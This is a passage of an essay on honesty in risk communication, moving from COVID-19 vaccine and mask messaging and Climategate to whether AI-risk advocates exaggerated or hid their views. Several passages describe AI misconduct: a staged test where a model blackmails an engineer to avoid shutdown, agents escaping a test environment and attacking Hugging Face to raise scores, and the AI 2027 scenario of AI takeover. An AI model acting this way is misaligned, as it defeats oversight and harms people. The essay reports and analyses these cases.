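In a study by Petersen and colleagues, people who read an open account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. An official who cares only about how many people get vaccinated this month might therefore prefer to keep quiet about the drawbacks. But vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories. The study didn't test outright lies, though, and an official who falsely described a flawed vaccine as excellent might have persuaded more people.

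A British experiment that measured trust found no such penalty for balance. According to The Communication Initiative, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 adults in April 2021 to read one of three messages. They adapted a persuasive message from National Health Service material encouraging vaccination, and wrote a balanced one that gave the benefits and risks, admitted uncertainty and answered likely misunderstandings in advance. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers found the balanced message no less trustworthy than the persuasive one. People who were neutral or negative about the vaccine, whom a persuasive campaign most needs to reach, found the balanced message slightly more trustworthy.

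Admitting uncertainty can reduce support. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner report five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that emphasising the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could reduce trust in science in some contexts. Playing it down could raise short-term support for policies based on the projections. But when scientists later revised the projections, that gain could shrink, and trust could even fall.

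Playing down uncertainty is therefore riskiest when officials will still need people's cooperation after changing their advice. Officials faced this problem with masks, which they had to persuade people to wear only weeks after telling them not to buy any.

These experiments measured people's reactions to messages in a survey, so they are weak evidence about trust years later. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined the longer-term harm more directly, in a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said what scientists and politicians told them about the disease had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% said key information was missing. But the survey included only hesitant people, who may have found fault with the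 messages because they already disliked the vaccines.

### Lost trust and party politics

Americans heard about the mask reversal from politicians as well as scientists. On the day the CDC recommended face coverings, Trump said he wouldn't wear one. By July, WNYC reported, masks had become a partisan issue. Someone who stopped trusting health officials that spring might have done so because the officials reversed their advice, because politicians she admired mocked them, or because those politicians persuaded her that the reversal was a lie.

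Kreps and Kriner showed that politicians can affect trust even when the scientists' conduct stays the same. They randomly assigned which critic of the science each participant heard about, and found that criticism from leading Democrats damaged trust more than criticism from leading Republicans. One possible reason is that people expected Democrats to defend scientists and so took their criticism more seriously.

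Fauci thought political conflict explained much of the hostility he met. He told Nieman Reports that advice about HIV/AIDS had also changed as scientists learned more, without causing the same division. He had an obvious interest in this explanation. He also acknowledged that HIV at first affected a much smaller part of the population. Far fewer Americans had to change their daily lives because of it.

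*Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study from January 2026, suggests that the pandemic's effect on trust also depended on how much people trusted science to begin with. It concerns South African internet users, not American health agencies, and analysed answers to an open question about whether their trust had changed. Fewer than half mentioned a change linked to the pandemic, and those who did mostly described a loss or little change. Losses were most common among people who trusted science least and least common among those who trusted it fully. The least trusting may have lost their faith in science during the pandemic, or they may have distrusted it all along and remembered the pandemic as the reason.

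The experiments give good evidence that vagueness and false certainty can reduce trust, and equally good evidence that partisan criticism can. They don't show how much each contributed to the distrust that followed the real pandemic, so they don't support the claim that noble lies destroyed Americans' trust in public health, or the claim that politics alone did.

### Being effective and being honest

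Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, described the temptation to shade the truth in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. People who accuse climate scientists of exaggerating have quoted him ever since, usually only in part. Schneider (1996) reprinted the whole passage after the economist Julian Simon misquoted him.

Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need public support and media coverage. So, he said, they "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make dramatic statements with little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means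 being both."

Simon's article quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue was printed, but according to Schneider, Simon's corrected version still left out the context. Schneider complained that most of his critics left out the last sentence of his original statement and the phrase about the double bind. He said he had been objecting to news media that gave scientists time to explain either the danger or the doubts, but not both, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the ends justify the means.

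Quoting him fairly means including that last sentence, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A scientist has to strike a balance only when she can't be both fully honest and fully effective, and then hoping to be both doesn't tell her what to leave out. She has to omit most of what she knows from a short interview, and she deceives listeners only if she means them to think the danger is more certain than she thinks it is.

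Schneider's practical advice is more useful than his hope. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing longer articles and books that give the caveats. He also wanted scientists to separate what could happen, and how likely it was, from what society should do, which depends on values. When they gave a probability, they were to explain its basis and say whether it was objective or subjective. Someone who hears only a short interview will miss the caveats in the books, so the metaphor itself has to convey the uncertainty.

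Two later episodes show how people can mistake a careless error or an unexplained shortcut for deliberate deception. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. No sound glacier research supported it. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but its authors didn't properly address their comments. In January 2010 the IPCC withdrew the claim and expressed regret. The failure to check such an alarming date is evidence of carelessness, but proving that someone lied would take further evidence, such as a message in which an author admitted not believing the date.

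Critics thought they had found messages of that kind in November 2009, when someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. One email mentioned a trick to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which had stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. A graph made in 1999 had used thermometer data to cover the gap. An independent review led by the former civil servant Muir Russell found no reason to doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but criticised their lack of openness. It also judged the graph misleading because the scientists hadn't explained how they had combined the two kinds of data.

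Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), compared national surveys of Americans from before and after the emails appeared. Belief in global warming and trust in climate scientists both fell, and they concluded that the emails had contributed. The loss of trust was concentrated among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than other sources about global warming. As with masks, the damage depended both on what scientists had done and on who was ready to believe the worst of them. Oil companies had spent years making the science look less settled than it was, so the accusers had a receptive audience.

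### Where AI differs from an epidemic

Health officials learned quickly that their mask advice was wrong. The CDC reversed it only five weeks after Adams's tweet, because infections spread fast and scientists could study how. Errors in estimates of AI risk take much longer to discover, so an expert who deliberately slants her public estimate could also be badly wrong in her private one and go on misleading people without finding out.

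Health officials also had remedies that made sense over a wide range of estimates. Vaccination would still have been good advice if Fauci's threshold had been wrong by twenty percentage points. AI experts who agree about the size of the danger can disagree about whether to slow development, regulate it or make sure a particular country develops the technology first, so frightening a legislator with a false number won't ensure that he chooses the remedy the researcher has in mind.

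Vaccination campaigns needed millions of people to agree to be vaccinated, whereas a law on AI might bind only a handful of companies. Lost trust might therefore do less immediate harm to AI policy than it did to public health.

Deception about AI may also be harder to prove. Reporters got Fauci's emails under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to federal agencies. The Act doesn't cover private AI companies or advocacy groups, so the public would usually see their correspondence only through a lawsuit, an official investigation or a leak.

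## Have people who warn about AI exaggerated?

Some people who warn about AI have made the danger look nearer, or experts look more alarmed, than their evidence supported, but there is little sign that they said things they didn't believe. Reporters can't request advocates' emails as they requested Fauci's, but anyone can compare the date in the title of *AI 2027*, one of the best-known warnings, with the forecasts its authors have published over the years.

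### The date in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. By early 2027 a leading American company has AI systems that can do nearly all of its programming. These systems speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence within about a year. China has stolen one of the company's models and is only months behind, so the Americans are afraid to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and AI systems that have gained control of both countries kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

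About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2027. By AGI the authors mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When they began drafting in January 2024, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027, the year by which he thought AGI was 50% likely. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. But 2027 was still roughly their mode, the year they thought most likely.

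A forecaster's mode can be years earlier than her median. Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, then 15% for 2027, 13% for 2028, 10% for 2029, 8% for 2030 and less for each year after that. Her mode is 2027, but her median falls in 2030, because

5 + 15 + 13 + 10 + 8 = 51%.

She also thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

The authors were open about all of this. Their first footnote said that the scenario showed roughly their mode, the outcome they thought most likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland announced it with the words "We are highly uncertain, of course". Scott Alexander, another co-author, asked in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no." He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about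 a one in five chance that things would go at least that quickly.

A reader who saw only the title and foreword would have missed most of these warnings. In the foreword, the authors called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". In November 2025 they added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were later.

### Why they kept 2027

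Alexander's reasons for keeping the date were that it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and that changing it would have been annoying. In *50* (2026), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast, Lifland also said that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

The team surveyed its members to choose the title. Kokotajlo first favoured "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like", but discussions convinced him that the title should be short and contain the year. One co-author later said that nobody's explicit reason for keeping 2027 was that it would spread better. He had given some weight to telling people that things could change very soon, but he wasn't sure this had affected his decision.

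Some defenders of the title argued that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. That may be true, but the same defence could be made of a date that none of the authors believed in, so it doesn't answer the complaint that readers got the wrong idea. A reader who thought the forecast too aggressive offered a better defence. He said that if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the title against the authors, and if it wasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

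One author conceded that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at the start, or rewritten the story with a later date once Kokotajlo's median moved. Lifland told Filan that the title had made people focus on the date more than the team expected. He still thought the overall effect was good, because many people came to take seriously the idea that AGI could arrive soon.

The statistical forecast published to support the scenario relied on many numbers that its authors had chosen by intuition. Critics said this reliance on intuition should have been stated more prominently. One author replied that he had hesitated to add a disclaimer because he thought the forecast was informative, and people unused to such forecasts might then dismiss it as useless. He wondered whether this was motivated reasoning.

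This is the closest the case comes to strategic silence, since he left out something true because of how readers might react. But he wanted to keep them from trusting the forecast too little, and didn't say he wanted them to trust it too much. Elsewhere in the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors told readers that "much of this is guesswork".

AI 2027 was not a lie by the traditional definition, because its authors said what they believed and published the estimates that contradict the simplest reading of its title. To show that they deliberately misled people, a critic would need evidence that they wanted readers to think AGI would probably come by 2027. Their footnote and launch posts are evidence against that. Lifland also said they wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

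But the title "AI 2027" did make AGI look a year nearer than Kokotajlo thought it was and four years nearer than Lifland thought, and they left it uncorrected because that was convenient. They could easily have been honest by adding a line under the title that read "our most likely year, though we think it will probably take longer".

The deaths in the racing ending raise a similar problem. Lifland told Filan he thought AI systems with the wrong goals would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone if they took over, and that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. A reader could easily conclude that the team considered extinction the normal result of a takeover.

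### What newspapers did with the forecast

In May 2025 the New York Times ran Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The headline omitted the distinction between a modal and a median forecast.

The following winter the authors published a new model with later dates, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc's headline said he had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, but even in the scenario people survive until 2030.

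AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists errors in press coverage of the team's forecasts. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team was confident about 2027. Several outlets compared the mode of the old forecast with dates the new model gave under median assumptions, which made the change look larger than it was. They also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, because the website displayed Lifland's by default. The team accepted part of the blame for the confusion between mode and median, since it hadn't displayed its old medians or new modes prominently.

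| | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, drafting begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026, clarification | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Their forecasts then began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November 2026 he debated the researcher Ege Erdil in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

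Other people who worry about AI think this goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He was concerned that some people had started treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

Kokotajlo's changes of mind are modest evidence that he is sincere. Someone exaggerating the danger for effect would have had little reason in 2025 to publish later dates, which invited headlines saying his predictions had failed.

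### "Half of AI researchers"

In a 2023 video called *The AI Dilemma*, the campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told viewers three times about a survey of more than 700 academics and researchers. They said half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Harris repeated the claim on television and in a *New York Times* article with Raskin and the historian Yuval Harari. The physicist Max Tegmark also made the claim in *Time*.

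In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of alarm about AI, traced the campaigners' claim to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 149 of them answered the question about extinction from AI, and 162 answered a version about extinction from people's inability to control AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people answered 10% or more. That is exactly half of the 162, but the campaigners' listeners would have imagined about 350 worried experts.

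If the organisers picked the 162 people at random from the 738, the share of all respondents who would have said 10% or more was probably between 42% and 58%. The low response rate matters more than the sample size. AI Impacts found everyone it contacted through two machine-learning conferences, and only 17% took part. The other 83% may have been less worried. It was accurate to say that half of those who answered gave a figure of 10% or more, but anyone who said "half of AI researchers" was guessing about people who hadn't replied.

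Harris also left out the survey question's other outcome, permanent and severe disempowerment, when he told his followers that half the experts "thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". A respondent who thought machines might take control of humanity could have answered 10% without thinking that anyone would die.

Weiss-Blatt presents all this as manipulation, citing Harris's remark to *60 Minutes* in 2022 that people share posts more when the language is outraged. The remark shows he knew that alarming claims spread, not that he knew this one was wrong. A summary that gives 738 as the number of respondents and 10% as the median is easy to misread. If Harris never checked, he was careless, and perhaps indifferent to the truth in the way Frankfurt described. Weiss-Blatt also objects that AI Impacts took money from organisations worried about AI. That funding gives it a motive to find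 alarming answers but is no evidence that it distorted them.

In later surveys by the same group, the median answer was 5% and then 10%. The slogan therefore went out of date and then became roughly right again, provided that the speaker says "half of those who replied" and includes disempowerment.

### Staged tests and real incidents

People can also exaggerate a test result by leaving out how researchers produced it. Suppose researchers place an AI model in a fictional company, tell it that an engineer will shut it down tomorrow, let it read emails about his affair, and block every other way of staying in operation. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him. This is worrying evidence about what the model will do under pressure, but a newspaper headline such as "AI blackmails engineer to avoid shutdown" would leave out that the engineer was fictional, that the researchers had blocked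 the alternatives, and that the model often behaved well.

The newspaper is to blame for the misunderstanding if the researchers explained the set-up clearly in their summary. The researchers share the blame if they put the threat in the press release but the set-up in an appendix. An advocate who has read the full report and quotes only the headline acts worse than the newspaper or the researchers, because she knows the headline will mislead her listeners.

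By late 2026 advocates could also point to real incidents. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes how hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get better test scores. Calling this "only a test" would be as misleading as the blackmail headline, though it would understate the danger rather than overstate it, because the agents attacked a real company.

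People who warn about AI can exaggerate real incidents too. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The article's examples include hacking a government website, but "problematic" can also describe much less serious behavior. An advocate who told an audience about tens of thousands of AI attacks would be claiming more than the companies had found.

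### Have they cried wolf?

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem, because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended. But nobody can show that a warning has failed unless it came with a date, and many of the most famous warnings didn't. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems gave no date for a disaster, and neither did the short statement on extinction risk that leading researchers and company heads signed the same year.

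Some warnings that gave dates did fail. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years, by 2023, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human race might not survive it. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast included a rise in AI-generated propaganda that, according to Astral Codex Ten, hadn't materialised by 2025. In the *AI 2027* story, China's government combines its AI companies' work in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computer chips a high priority. Its authors wrote in August 2026 that this apparently hadn't happened. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error.

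Other warnings placed events too late. In his 2021 forecast, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. Alexander thought the forecast as a whole had held up remarkably well, though he was by then working with Kokotajlo and promoting the sequel.

*AI 2027* has predicted the pace of AI better than its title might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. The project considered the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The scenario also put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the actual gap was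 about seven months.

They graded their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. But their errors were ordinary, unlike predicting the end of the world on a specific date. They calculated that at three-quarters of the story's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 instead of early that year.

Most of the frightening predictions can't be judged yet. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would emerge within 5 to 20 years, which can't be proved wrong until 2043. *AI 2027* dates the human deaths in its scenario to 2030. Newer forecasts from the same team are harder to refute, because since August 2026 they have described what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down and AGI doesn't arrive, the forecasts won't have failed. This condition is reasonable, because a warning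 that leads people to prevent a disaster shouldn't count as a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the "Y2K" date bug before 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that they had worried about nothing. But someone who had exaggerated a danger could also claim that the warnings prevented it.

The evidence so far doesn't show that people who warn about AI have repeatedly predicted catastrophes that failed to come, but they have sometimes proposed rules that look too strict in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended stringent controls on a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity if they had the wrong goals. The class started at a level of computing power that Meta's Llama 2, already free to download, had probably passed. Recommending precautions against a possible danger isn't the same as predicting it, though a public tired of alarms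 may not notice the difference.

The largest test will come at the end of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, people who know only the scenario's title will remember it as a failed prediction and may trust other warnings less, as in the worked example of the false alarms. It won't help much that the authors had thought a later date more likely.

### Choosing the message that works

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a different complaint, that organisations opposed to AI survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against it, then spread the ones that work. He cites a large study by a British group that tested alarming messages. Warnings of human extinction largely failed. Warnings about AI in warfare and environmental damage did better, and people also responded to warnings about job losses and harm to children.

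Campaigners who test messages are not necessarily deceiving anyone. A health charity may find that smokers care more about their children's lungs than their own, and can truthfully talk about the children. A campaign becomes dishonest when the campaigner doesn't believe its message. Ng argues that data centres do far less environmental harm than the public thinks. If he is right, an advocate who knows this but still campaigns on that harm because it polls well is misleading people or lying to them. Ng doesn't identify anyone who has done so. He says he looks at whether a group holds a consistent position or just promotes whatever will sway the public at the time. Inconsistency is a sensible reason for suspicion, but some people sincerely worry about extinction, jobs and children all at once.

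The study also weakens the case for exaggerating the risk of extinction, because if hearing about extinction doesn't move people to act, hearing a higher estimate of the risk may not either.

Ng exempts people who sincerely worry that AI may lead to human extinction. He strongly disagrees with them but respects their intellectual honesty. His exemption should cover Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is far more frightening than *AI 2027*, but it states what they believe would happen if anyone built superintelligence with anything like present methods. They may be badly overconfident, and critics can attack their reasons, but a charge of strategic overstatement would need evidence something like a private message in which they gave much lower odds. Lifland would be exaggerating if he published a book under the same title,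 because he thinks it less than 50% likely that AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

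## Have people who warn about AI hidden how worried they are?

Some critics accuse people who warn about AI of sounding calmer in public than they are in private. Most of these critics are very worried about AI themselves. What they describe has probably happened, but their evidence is mostly private conversations that nobody else can check.

### The charge of tactical silence

In *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour accused people who warn about AI of hiding how worried they are. The two had talked to AI safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting the development of AGI. Too many of these people argued that a halt would be great but won't happen, so they would push for something feasible. They said nobody would take them seriously about the feasible policy if they also admitted to wanting a halt, so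 they would choose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour called this lying, and said that people who did it to win influence were lying for personal gain. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They said many people in AI safety loudly endorsed these policies but kept quiet about their belief that, in a saner world, all AGI development would stop at once. As a result, Leahy and Alfour were often told that they were in the minority and that most of the field thought there was an acceptable way to continue.

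Tactical silence could greatly distort a legislator's picture of expert opinion. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts privately want AGI development to stop, but 50 of them talk only about a milder policy. A legislator who listens to all 100 will hear only ten call for a stop and conclude that 10% of experts want one. Those ten will look like extremists, which gives the other 50 another reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Alfour accepted that anyone who spoke up alone would suffer for it at first, but thought that people who spoke up together would gain allies.

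Their post quotes some of the excuses they heard, such as "it doesn't feel like lying", but doesn't name the people who gave them or show how many behaved this way. It accuses Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence" but gives no evidence of what he believed, and someone who doesn't call for a stop may not want one.

In the most popular reply, a commenter called Daniel objected that they were stretching the word "lie". He agreed that hiding one's beliefs like this is misleading and arguably dishonest, but said people don't generally call it a lie. Daniel is right about the word under the traditional definition, which requires a statement that the speaker believes is false, but people can deceive others without lying. He also denied that it is dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long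 as she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere. Another commenter complained that Daniel was arguing about wording and avoiding the substance.

### When a compromise misleads

The minimum-wage example works because listeners expect campaigners to ask for what they can get. Few people who hear "$15" conclude that the speaker would refuse $20. They don't expect this of a safety expert. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge can safely carry ten tonnes, but recommends a limit of twenty because she expects the council to reject anything lower. The council will probably conclude that twenty tonnes is safe. She could avoid this by saying, "Ten tonnes would be safe. If you won't accept that, twenty is better than no limit."

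An AI expert who privately wants AI development to stop can likewise support a law on safety testing without deceiving anyone. She can leave that wish out of a short speech about the law. But she misleads her listeners if she calls the law a sensible middle way so that they will think she opposes a stop. She is lying if she says the law would make it safe to continue, or if she answers "no" when a legislator asks whether she would prefer a stop.

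Leahy and Alfour sometimes describe the offence in this narrower way, as saying things mainly to mislead people about what you believe. Elsewhere they include any concealment that predictably leaves people with a false belief. The expert's short speech would be an offence under this broader definition, even if she left out her wish only because she lacked time.

Someone can also want a stop "in a saner world" and sincerely oppose one in this world. She may think a stop would work only if every country joined, and that if the most careful companies stopped alone, the reckless ones would take the lead. She can argue against a pause by one company without hiding anything, as long as she doesn't let people think she is comfortable with the race.

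### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses people of cowardice rather than lying. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. "My worries are much bigger than that," the official replied. The official feared that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

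In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, Soares argues that the guests' approach is worse than useless because milder substitute concerns sound insincere. He says a speaker who thinks bioterrorism is a secondary problem will struggle to argue that it is the main one, because she knows why it isn't. Her listeners will notice the strain and decide that she is either confused or not being frank. He adds that rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

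The dinner is weak evidence for this. Soares can't share all the details, and others have suggested to him that officials may just say what they think their supporters want to hear. His claim that people are good at spotting dishonesty is also doubtful, given how successful con artists are.

Soares's other evidence is the response to the book, which does not soften its message. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and some of these praised the book privately, so they may have been hiding their own worries. Soares also had an interest in believing that frankness works, because he was asking readers to pre-order the book.

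Soares's test for cowardice depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who fears bioweapons most is being frank when she says "We can all agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons", but the same remark is cowardly if she thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. The test requires her to say plainly what she thinks the main problem is, without exaggerating to alarm people. It also allows compromise. Soares is happy for her to tell a senator that he needn't agree with her and that they can work together where their interests overlap.

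Bold speakers can still mislead people. Soares suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. Some of those people are very worried, but others, such as Yann LeCun, think the risk is tiny. A listener who hears only the question could easily think that eminent scientists agree that the risk is serious.

### The dispute over SB 1047

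Soares and a friend disagree about whether franker language would have helped SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares says the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While the friend and others were drafting it, Soares advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause human extinction, and to propose rules strong enough to prevent that. The first drafts included only slight enforcement powers, which the legislature soon weakened.

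The friend thought the veto proved Soares wrong. If even the weakened bill was slightly too controversial, a milder one might have become law. (California did enact a milder law, SB 53, the following year.)

Soares drew the opposite conclusion from politicians' comments on AI regulation in general. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance that it would protect big companies from new competitors. Soares inferred that politicians saw an ordinary dispute about a growing industry because nobody had told them plainly about extinction. He also thought the bill's modest demands made the danger harder to believe in, since supporters who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

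He admits that the veto doesn't settle the matter, since each of them could explain it. But a franker and stricter bill would probably have been more likely to fail, because AI companies would have had more reason to lobby against it, and it's hard to see which opponents would have changed sides because it was stricter. Soares could reply that legislators would at least have learned from a frank bill what its authors feared, even if it failed.

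The friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept. But they still weren't sure the bill should have been bolder, because frankness that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

The drafters didn't deceive anyone just by asking for less than they wanted. Requiring safety reports doesn't imply that reports are enough to prevent extinction. The drafters would have misled legislators if they had presented the bill as a full answer to their own fears, or had denied those fears when asked.

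### What frank messages do

The best evidence for leading with other concerns comes from a test of campaign messages in the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested three messages on each of six themes, including jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, the 1,063 participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

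This method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages well but doesn't show how strong any of them is. Someone who found all 18 messages persuasive would still have had to pick a least compelling one each time. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, but they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do poorly.

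Campaigners may not have to choose between talking about extinction and talking about more familiar concerns. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people registered their reactions to messages about AI as they heard them. The most successful story began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. It worked with conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups can help find a promising message, but they are too small to show how the country would respond to it.

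Another reason to keep quiet about extinction is the fear that talking about it will distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, or no headlines. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about existential risks. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but this result was borderline after statistical correction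 and didn't recur in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so they can attribute the differences to the headlines. But they measured opinions soon after a short exposure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that concern about extinction could still distract funders and regulators from present harms, even if it doesn't distract individual readers.

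Longer texts can change some opinions in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, participants had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The drop in confidence is inconvenient for anyone using alarm to win support for safety tests. The results were inconclusive on whether participants changed their views about people losing control of AI.

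These results compare the same people before and after reading, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a randomly chosen group that read something else. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which may explain some of the change. They asked the same question about AI's effect on society both times, so that result is more reliable.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how a live audience responded to a frank warning from Soares. He spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from a physicist and questions from the audience. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI development went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

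The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after the talk. Soares is also one of the two authors. The survey shows that a frank talk needn't put off an interested audience, but it can't show how an uninterested one would react.

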